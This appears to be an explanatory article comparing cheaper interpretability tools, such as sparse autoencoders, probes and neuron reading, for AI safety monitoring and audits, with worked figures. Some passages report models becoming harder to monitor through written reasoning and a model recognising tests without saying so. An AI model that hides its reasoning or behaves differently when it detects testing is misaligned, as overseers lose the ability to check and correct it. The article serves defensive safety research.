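# When a cheaper interpretability tool is good enough to rely on for safety decisions

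## Sparse autoencoders and the safety decisions they inform

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. Interpretability tools for language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents, read the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Safety teams use these readings when they decide whether to release a model or block one of its replies. The tools differ widely in cost, and a team that wants to spend less needs to know whether a cheaper tool would lead it to the same decisions. The reference tool is the more expensive one that the team relies on now, and the substitute is the cheaper one that would replace it.

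One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE can be either the reference tool or the substitute, depending on which tool it is compared with.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often a list of several thousand numbers. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but people can't interpret the raw numbers directly (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

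Most tools for reading activations are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a model represents a concept, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space, and that each activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept applies. A concept that the model represents this way is called a feature.

A thousand-dimensional space can hold at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when it is present, and the second subtracts 1. A readout that takes a positive value as the first feature and a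 negative value as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are.

Three features can share a plane in much the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, the overlap produces negative readings for the other two, and setting negative values to zero recovers all three exactly. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, so no readout can distinguish that state from one in which none is active. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features are active at once, but it can cause a simple linear tool to miss a feature that the model represents.

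Researchers proposed superposition to explain why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. This mixing is the usual reason for training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for directions in the network's activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed, and that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the model's computation at once. If they are right, researchers can get some of what an SAE offers without training one.

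### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths z, most of them zero, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for these tools, give the standard form, which in slightly different letters is:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W and b are the encoder's learned weights and offsets, and c is the decoder's offset. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, scaled to length 1. A latent is one unit of this dictionary, with a fixed direction and a strength that changes from token to token. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and a group at OpenAI trained one with 16 million on activations from GPT-4.

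In an invented example, the activation is (1.7, 2.2, 0.7, −0.3) and the dictionary has eight latents. The encoder leaves three latents above zero, and c is zero.

| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| Chemistry | 1.0 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Polite request | 0.5 | (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) | (0.4, 0, 0, −0.3) |
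| Sum | | | (1.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.3) |

The sum differs from the activation by 0.1 in two of the four numbers. Those four unreadable numbers can now be described as mostly French, some chemistry and a little politeness. The SAE supplies only the strengths and directions. A person or a language model then names each latent by looking at the passages on which it is active.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

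loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, 0.02 in the example. The second is the sum of the strengths, 3.5 in the example, times a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Without the second term, the SAE could spread every activation across hundreds of latents, which would explain nothing. With a larger λ, fewer latents are active and the reconstruction is usually worse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

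Later designs mostly change how the SAE selects its active latents. The ReLU SAE controls sparsity only through λ, and its penalty also pushes latent strengths below the values that would give the best reconstruction. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. BatchTopK fixes the total for a batch of tokens instead, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold. Matryoshka SAEs keep the batch-level limit but train nested dictionaries, in which the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. This discourages narrow latents from replacing a general latent on some of the cases it should cover.

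Shi and colleagues rightly distinguish a "latent", which is something the SAE has learned, from a "feature", which is something the model represents. Evidence is needed to determine whether a given latent matches a feature.

### Probes, and monitors that read text

A linear probe is simpler than an SAE. A researcher collects activations from labeled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fits a linear classifier with one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset. The classifier outputs a single score for a single property. A probe can detect only the property in its training labels, whereas an SAE needs no labels and can find concepts that nobody had listed. A probe can also predict a property accurately when the model makes no use of it because, as Shi and colleagues note, even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable.

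Some of the most compute-intensive interpretability tools use whole language models to interpret activations. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation in plain language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. An SAE takes less compute than such a tool but more than a probe.

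Other monitors are language models that read what another model has written and done, without using its activations, and flag anything suspicious. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier agent now typically monitors another in this way. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), or both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper that compared these approaches, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions.

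Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer source of information. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories and institutes, warned that the opportunity to read a model's reasoning might be fragile. By December 2026 there was evidence of decline. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Lindsey also cited an OpenAI report that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

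Lindsey writes for Anthropic's interpretability team, which has an interest in making the case for interpretability, but the British institute reached a similar view from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the institute's pre-release testing to track the properties that make models monitorable. It found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

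Anthropic's team has accordingly moved away from trying to decompose a model fully into understandable parts. Lindsey now gives priority to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations directly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

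A text-reading monitor is a natural reference for testing a substitute, because its verdicts come with reasons that a person can check. It becomes less adequate as models write down less of their reasoning. A team that accepts a probe because it agrees with the text monitor has tested the probe only on misbehaviour that shows in the text. The team wants the probe mainly to detect thinking that the model never writes down, and the agreement is no evidence that the probe can do this.

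### Audits and live monitoring

Safety teams use these tools in two ways. One is auditing, which means searching a model for flaws that nobody has specified in advance, usually before release. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases in which the model represented a conversation as a test without stating this in its output. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in use. Investigations after an incident are similar to audits because the investigators don't know beforehand what they will find.

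Live monitoring must check every exchange for a harm specified in advance, such as help with a cyberattack, within limits on cost and delay. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes its purpose as detecting concerning behaviour and triggering an automatic safeguard or a human review. Developers often combine several tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose lowest layer is activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and automated investigation. People handle the response.

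*Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers look for the important latents active in a transcript with worrying behaviour, then reuse those latents as probes on other transcripts. The search is laborious because an SAE with 100 active latents per token gives 50,000 readings on a 500-token transcript, and many of them concern grammar or particular words.

The same error can do more harm in one setting than in another. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% (the share of harmful exchanges it flags) and a false-positive rate of 1% (the share of harmless exchanges it flags). The monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges, misses 10 and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a cheaper monitor has a recall of 85%, it misses five more harmful exchanges a day. If its false-positive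 rate is 2%, reviewers or more expensive monitors must check nearly 10,000 more harmless exchanges a day, or the service blocks thousands of people who did nothing wrong. How much the five extra misses matter depends on the harm they allow. One successful attack on a hospital may outweigh any saving, and a user who finds a gap in the monitor can use it again. If only flagged exchanges get further checks, later checks can't catch what the first monitor misses.

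In an audit, missing a flaw is much worse than raising a false alarm. An investigator can check a false alarm in a few hours by changing the prompt or trying a different tool, so an auditor might reasonably follow nine false leads to find one real flaw. A missed flaw remains in the released model and can affect every conversation the model has.

False reassurance means wrongly concluding that there is no problem because a tool found none. An operator who trusts a monitor that raises no alerts may switch off the others, though user complaints and incidents will probably correct the mistake in time. An audit that finds nothing can become part of the case for releasing a model, and the search may end there. For an auditor, a substitute tool that finds less but looks equally thorough is therefore more dangerous than one that produces extra false positives.

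### The missing list of features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check an interpretability tool. Karvonen and colleagues start their benchmark from this problem, noting that without true labels, researchers train SAEs on proxy metrics such as sparsity and reconstruction error, which are easier to measure than usefulness. A good score on these metrics doesn't guarantee that an SAE is useful. For example, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could in theory give every activation its own latent, which would make reconstruction perfect with one active latent per token but teach researchers nothing about the model.

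Researchers have come close to a list in a few narrow cases. In one, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Earlier work had established which properties of the sentence the model uses. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from those properties and compared SAEs with it. According to Shi and colleagues' account of the study, SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to this dictionary on tests of whether it captures and controls the model's behaviour, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. The general SAEs had also received less tuning, which explains an unknown part of the gap. Still, auditors normally use SAEs trained on general text, because they don't know which task will matter.

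The lack of a list of the model's own features matters less for monitoring than for auditing. Monitoring for a named harm only requires reading that property from the activations accurately enough, which labelled examples can test whether or not the tool has found the model's own features. An auditor often wants to claim more, for instance that a certain latent explains why the model misbehaved. To support that claim, the auditor must intervene by changing the latent's strength and measuring whether the behaviour changes with it. Even if the intervention succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know what else the tool missed.

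Testing an auditing tool requires a model with a known flaw, so researchers train a model organism, a model with a deliberately planted hidden flaw, and see whether an auditor with the tool can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind, on which AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines. Such a benchmark provides a known answer only for the planted flaw.

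## The cheaper tools and what each one saves

Instead of a large SAE, a team can train a smaller one, build a dictionary without training, reuse an SAE made for an earlier version of the model, fit a probe, or read the model's own neurons. Whether any of these saves compute or labour overall depends on what the team counts. The team uses training compute once, including the compute needed to run the model over a large body of text and collect activations, but it uses compute on every token for as long as the tool is in use. People also spend time labelling examples for a probe, or reading passages to work out what a latent or neuron responds to. An auditor who examines 10,000 transcripts once and an operator who monitors a million exchanges a day may therefore rank the same two tools in opposite orders.

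### A smaller or less-trained SAE

The simplest way to save compute is to give the SAE fewer latents. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) timed this on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 numbers in each activation. Cutting a TopK SAE from 12,288 latents to 3,072, and from 128 active latents per token to 32, reduced the arithmetic by three-quarters. Training time fell by about two-thirds, from 1.05 to 0.36 microseconds per token, and so did the time to encode a token in use, from 0.37 to 0.12 microseconds.

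These timings exclude the compute needed to run Pythia itself. At 0.36 to 1.05 microseconds per token, training on the 500 million tokens that Choi and colleagues used takes an H100 graphics processor three to nine minutes. For larger models, collecting the activations takes a lot of compute, and a smaller SAE doesn't reduce it because the model must still process the same text. Training on less text reduces the compute for both collecting activations and training the SAE. An SAE can also have more parameters than the model it is trained on. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, has about 2 billion parameters, while the largest public SAEs for it have almost 5 billion each.

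A smaller dictionary gives researchers a coarser view of the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* compares dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution. A small dictionary might have one latent for chemistry where a large one has separate latents for chemistry homework and nerve agents. A monitor that must allow the homework and block the nerve agents couldn't use the single latent to tell them apart.

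How much detail a smaller dictionary loses depends on the SAE's design. In Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found one latent for plants in a small dictionary trained with their own method. A dictionary four times as large had separate latents for plant species, cultivation and flowers. A ReLU SAE had nearly the same plant latent at both sizes, so the larger version added little for this concept. Choi and colleagues chose the example by hand, but their count over whole dictionaries showed the same difference between the methods.

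Training on less text is riskier for rare concepts, and many of the harms that a safety team looks for are rare in ordinary text. A concept that appears on one token in a million turns up about 500 times in 500 million tokens, but only five times in 5 million. Choi and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the true directions. The SAEs recovered those directions much less accurately when some appeared far more often than others.

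### Building a dictionary without training

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) replaces the learned dictionary with a collection of real activations. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build it as follows:

1. Start with a small dictionary of common activations, each scaled to length 1.
2. Take a new activation, find the dictionary entry that correlates with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively, and subtract that entry's contribution.
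3. Repeat the search on what remains until the permitted number of entries is used up.
4. Measure the squared error that is left. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, scale the new activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary.
5. Continue through the text, and remove duplicate entries.

The search in the second and third steps is called matching pursuit. Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0) and the search may use one entry. If the next activation is (3, 1), the entry accounts for (3, 0) and leaves a squared error of 1. That error exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the activation joins the dictionary as roughly (0.95, 0.32), and the dictionary can rebuild a later activation of (6, 2) almost exactly. A lower threshold produces a larger dictionary and better reconstructions.

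ITDA needs far less data and training time than an SAE. It performed best with 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs Leask and colleagues compared it with were trained on hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 small, building an ITDA dictionary took 8 minutes on average, while training an SAE on comparable hardware took two to eight hours. Leask and colleagues describe ITDA as 100 times faster to train, but these figures work out to 15 to 60 times faster.

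The quality of ITDA's reconstructions varies by model. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved more of the models' performance than ReLU SAEs and less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Gemma is the newer and larger model, so a team working with a modern model should expect the poorer result until its own tests show otherwise.

Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using a consumer graphics card and a million activations. At the time, public SAEs covered models of up to 27 billion parameters. There is little evidence that these dictionaries are useful, because collecting enough activations to benchmark them was too expensive. Instead, Leask and colleagues showed three hand-picked entries from the 70-billion-parameter model, which responded to the word "How",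 to surprise, and to offers of help with homework.

ITDA can save some reading time because every entry comes with the passage and token that produced it. But these labels can mislead. The entry for homework help came from the token "a", and only the surrounding passage gave a clue to what the entry responded to. Leask and colleagues suggest ITDA for very large models and for projects that need many dictionaries, such as one for each stage of a model's training. They don't recommend it as a general replacement where public SAEs exist.

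### The amortisation gap

ITDA takes less compute to train but more to run on each token, because it must search its dictionary for every activation. An SAE's encoder avoids the search by computing all the strengths in one pass. Sparse coding, the older approach, searches separately for the few strengths that best rebuild each activation, usually by improving a guess over many steps. The amortisation gap is the accuracy that the one-pass encoder loses compared with the best result such a search could find.

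The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows where the loss comes from. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, an encoder whose weights match the directions outputs 1 for it. When the first and second are both active at strength 1, they partly cancel, and the encoder outputs 0.5 for each. Doubling the weights would correct the output for the pair, but the encoder would then output 2 for a feature active on its own. A search that allows only positive strengths recovers the correct values, 1 and 1, because no other positive combination of one or two directions rebuilds that activation.

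Some searches would miss it. Matching pursuit, as ITDA uses it, allows negative strengths, so it would describe the same activation as the third feature at −1. It would reconstruct the activation perfectly while naming a feature that was absent. Large negative strengths were very rare in the Llama dictionary, at fewer than one in 100,000.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this result. Suppose N features share M dimensions, with M smaller than N, and up to K features can be active at once, where K is at least 2. If M is at least K log(N/K) and the directions are sufficiently distinct, a search can recover each feature's strength, though its sign may be ambiguous. An encoder made of one linear step and one nonlinear step can't recover the strengths in every case. Its readings before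 the nonlinear step depend on only M numbers, so they can vary in only M independent ways, too few to get every combination right.

The size of the gap depends on how good the dictionary is. Choi and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, then kept each dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder's strengths with ones found by a 50-step search. For a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 latents, the average correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with about 12,000 latents, it stayed at 0.02 because the SAE had learned the wrong directions, which no choice of strengths could correct.

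Evidence from real models is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on GPT-2 small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 latents. Sparse coding had a slightly higher reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE (0.070 against 0.061), though it used fewer latents, and its latents were about as easy to describe. O'Neill and colleagues think their sparse coding was poorly tuned. An encoder with one extra layer reduced the error to 0.055, and its latents were much easier to describe, so a modest increase in compute may help more than sparse coding's full search.

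Choi and colleagues also measured how long a search takes. The table gives their times for Pythia-160M in microseconds per token. MP-SAE learns its dictionary by training but, like ITDA, finds the strengths by matching pursuit. ConSDL, their own method, uses sparse coding both in training and in use.

| Design | Training, 3,072 latents | Training, 12,288 latents | In use, 3,072 latents | In use, 12,288 latents |
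|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| TopK SAE | 0.36 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| MP-SAE | 2.23 | 7.14 | 2.38 | 31.06 |
| ConSDL | 3.00 | 10.45 | 2.28 | 8.22 |

At the larger size, ConSDL takes about 10 times as long to train as a TopK SAE and 22 times as long to use, but its dictionaries are more repeatable. Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different latents, so a latent that an auditor relies on may disappear when someone retrains the SAE. Across four language and vision models, ConSDL's directions agreed between training runs 17.6% better than the average of six SAE designs, and its strengths agreed 35.9% better. But when Choi and colleagues tested whether single latents picked out named concepts in text, ConSDL did about as well as the best SAEs. A team that mainly wants to detect such concepts would gain little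 from using ConSDL instead.

These timings also give a rough idea of when ITDA stops saving time overall. If its search takes as long as MP-SAE's at the smaller size, each token takes about 2.3 microseconds longer than with a TopK SAE. For an auditor reading 10,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each, that adds 23 seconds, which is trivial beside the hours saved in training. A service that handles a million exchanges of the same length every day would use up a two-hour training saving in about three days. The estimate combines times from different hardware and from two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but the two uses differ so much that even a considerable error would not change the comparison.

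### Reusing an SAE after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune one model into many versions, each trained further for a particular purpose. A team can pass each version's activations through the SAE trained on the original model instead of training a new one. This avoids all the extra SAE training and lets the team reuse the descriptions that people or language models have already written for the latents. Running the SAE still takes the same compute per token.

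Reusing an old dictionary works if fine-tuning leaves most of the model's directions in place. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues that found examples of SAEs transferring between the base and fine-tuned versions of a model. The study's title says they "usually" do. Shone and Dunlap reported that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in the original training, which suggests that the old dictionary would still cover much of what a fine-tuned model does.

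An SAE trained before fine-tuning has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. The concept ends up in the reconstruction error or activates latents whose descriptions are about something else. Researchers have used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several models together, to find features in a fine-tuned model that its base version lacked. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed is therefore looking for what a reused SAE is most likely to miss.

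Reusing the SAE is more defensible when the team is tracking a concept that the original model already represented. Even then, the team should compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the two versions of the model, using the kind of text the tool will process. This requires only a sample of text and no training.

### Linear probes on raw activations

A probe computes one weighted sum per token, the same work that an SAE's encoder does for one latent. An SAE with 12,288 latents therefore needs about 12,000 times as much arithmetic per token. If the team already knows which latent it wants, a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE lets it compute that latent alone, with about as much arithmetic as a probe, but a TopK SAE has to compute all its latents to find the strongest.

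This difference may matter less in live monitoring than it seems. The service already has to run the model to answer its users, so getting the activations takes almost no extra compute. Running even a model as small as Pythia-160M takes more than 10 times as much arithmetic as encoding with the 12,288-latent SAE, so replacing an SAE with a probe saves only a small part of the total. If a probe instead replaces a second language model that reads every exchange, the team saves all the compute that model would have used.

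Probes replace much of the computation with human work. If a probe needs 2,000 labelled examples and each takes a minute to check, the checking takes about 33 hours for one harm and 670 hours for 20. A language model can label the examples faster, but someone must then check its labels. An SAE avoids the labelling, but someone still has to find the relevant latents and confirm what they respond to.

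When a team can name a harm and give examples of it, a probe may be no less accurate than an SAE. Leask and colleagues note that SAEs are worse than other methods at identifying named concepts. A probe finds only what its labels cover, so it can replace an SAE more easily in a monitor than in an open-ended audit.

### The model's own neurons

A neuron here is one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block in each layer of a language model. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's strength, to the model's running activation. The model computes these strengths whenever it runs, so reading them requires no training, no labels and almost no extra compute. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in Anthropic's fellows programme argued that this judgement was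 wrong, or at least out of date.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence of neurons with unrelated jobs. In one 2023 study, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another from that year, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

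Cammarata says these shares depend on how the researcher treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, gave more precise results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations tested raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, whereas a safety monitor has to tell a harmful request from a harmless one on the same subject.

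In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the model's output. They answer three objections to interpreting neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

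One of their examples shows that a neuron with a clear effect on the output can still be a poor detector of any one subject. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to understand, which supports their argument, but an operator who monitored it to detect password cracking would also flag Bible study.

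Other research supports starting with neurons when explaining behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that traced how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit it found (the connected parts responsible for the behaviour) was about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from SAE latents. Another study found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do addition, both in sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours.

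Critics question whether the Goodfire results apply to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons they tested, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% and the smallest 37.9%. Larger models needed more neurons even though these were a smaller share of the total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Explaining a larger model's behaviour may therefore require reading more neurons, even if each is easy to understand.

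The type of model may explain part of the difference. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, found that neurons in such models are less likely to mix concepts than neurons in dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Cammarata, however, reports roughly similar results for both types. The disagreement matters less for the largest models, since most of them now use a mixture of experts.

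It is also unclear how well the results hold for unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), gibberish, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This doesn't show that neurons fail on such text, but the missing evidence is a serious gap for a safety team because attackers choose inputs unlike ordinary text.

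Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that learned features score as more interpretable than neurons on standard tests. But it also finds that many features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP block, are close copies of single neurons. Most of the features that change from one training run to the next are not such copies. A team that trains a transcoder may therefore spend part of its effort recovering neurons the model already had.

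For a team with no SAE for its model, neurons are a sensible first thing to try. The team can read them without training anything, but understanding them takes work. Tigges and colleagues needed AI agents to run experiments and write descriptions of the neurons, and someone still has to choose which neurons to trust. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so skipping the training and labelling can reduce accuracy.

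### Costs and losses side by side

The table compares each option with training a large SAE for the model in question.

| Tool | What it saves | What it still costs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SAE | About two-thirds of the time to train and to use (TopK, 12,288 to 3,072 latents, Pythia-160M) | Collecting the same activations; describing the latents | Fine distinctions between concepts |
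| SAE trained on less text | Training time and collection of activations, roughly in proportion to the text | The same compute per token; describing the latents | Rare concepts |
| ITDA | Most of the training: 8 minutes against 2–8 hours (GPT-2 small) | A search on every token, perhaps 20 to 80 times as slow as a TopK encoder (MP-SAE timings, Pythia-160M) | Reconstruction quality: worse than TopK on Pythia, and much worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B |
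| SAE reused after fine-tuning | All training, and most of the work of describing latents | The same compute per token; a check on the fine-tuned model | Concepts that fine-tuning introduced |
| Linear probe | Nearly all compute: one weighted sum against 12,288 (for an SAE of that size) | Labelled examples for every property | Any harm that nobody labelled |
| The model's own neurons | All training and labels, and nearly all compute per token | Finding, describing and checking the neurons | Some detection accuracy; reliability on unusual text is unknown |

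## Measuring reconstruction, sparsity and lost model performance

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations, how many latents they use, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructions replace the original activations. A team can measure all of this on ordinary, unlabelled text, so these are often the first figures available for a cheaper substitute. But they are averages over many tokens, and a safety team may care about only a few of those tokens.

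### Reconstruction error and explained variance

The mean squared error (MSE) of an SAE is the squared distance between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, averaged over tokens:

MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

Activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others, so an MSE of 2 might be excellent in one model and terrible in another. Researchers therefore divide the MSE by the error they would get by ignoring x and always guessing the average activation, x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and the explained variance is the remainder:

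FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

explained variance = 1 − FVU

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the SAE's error is 2, the FVU is 20% and the explained variance is 80%.

This ratio can still be badly misleading. In many language models a few activations are enormous compared with the rest, often including the one for the first token of a text. These massive activations stretch the data along a single direction, which can then hold nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the FVU into a part along that direction and a part everywhere else. If the direction holds a share s of the variance, then:

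FVU = s × (FVU along the direction) + (1 − s) × (FVU everywhere else)

The SAEs they trained reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, s was about 99.9%, which left only about 0.1% of the variance outside that direction. The SAEs for that model failed to explain 33% of this remainder, but their overall explained variance was still 99.96%.

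Public SAEs vary widely in this respect. Delisle and Tan found that for Gemma Scope 2, a collection from Google, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the overall FVU. For Qwen Scope it was about 99 times the overall FVU, but most of that difference disappeared when they excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. The two figures were nearly equal for the older Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope.

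The same SAE's results can also vary widely with how the tester prepares the activations. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU on raw activations, but 1.03 times on activations rescaled to a common length. A team comparing a substitute with its reference tool should therefore prepare the activations the same way for both and calculate explained variance with and without the dominant direction.

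### Lost model performance

An SAE can reconstruct most of an activation and still lose the part the model uses. To check for this, researchers run the model on some text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on it. They then compare the patched model's predictions with the original's.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the text, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 8% would have a loss of about 2.5 nats, and a perfect model would have a loss of zero.

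Loss recovered puts the patched model's loss on a scale between the original loss and the loss after removing the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with activation removed − patched loss) / (loss with activation removed − original loss)

Suppose that a model's original loss is 2.50, its patched loss is 2.60, and its loss is 12.0 when every number in the activation is set to zero. Then:

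(12.0 − 2.60) / (12.0 − 2.50) = 9.4 / 9.5 = 98.9%

Another researcher might remove the activation by replacing it with the average activation, which does less damage. If that gives a loss of 5.0, the same SAE scores:

(5.0 − 2.60) / (5.0 − 2.50) = 2.4 / 2.5 = 96%

The SAE adds 0.10 nats of loss in both cases. Setting activations to zero makes the score look better because it damages the model so badly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing at random gives a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 12.0 does worse than guessing, and almost any reconstruction will look good by comparison.

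The zero baseline also makes large differences between SAEs look like a few percentage points. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports a ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M that added 0.404 nats to the model's loss and recovered 94.5% of the loss. An improved version with the same number of active latents added 0.187 nats and recovered 97.5%. The added loss fell by more than half, but the percentage recovered rose by only three points. The added loss in nats is therefore more useful than the percentage, and a team that has only the percentage needs to know which baseline was used to calculate it.

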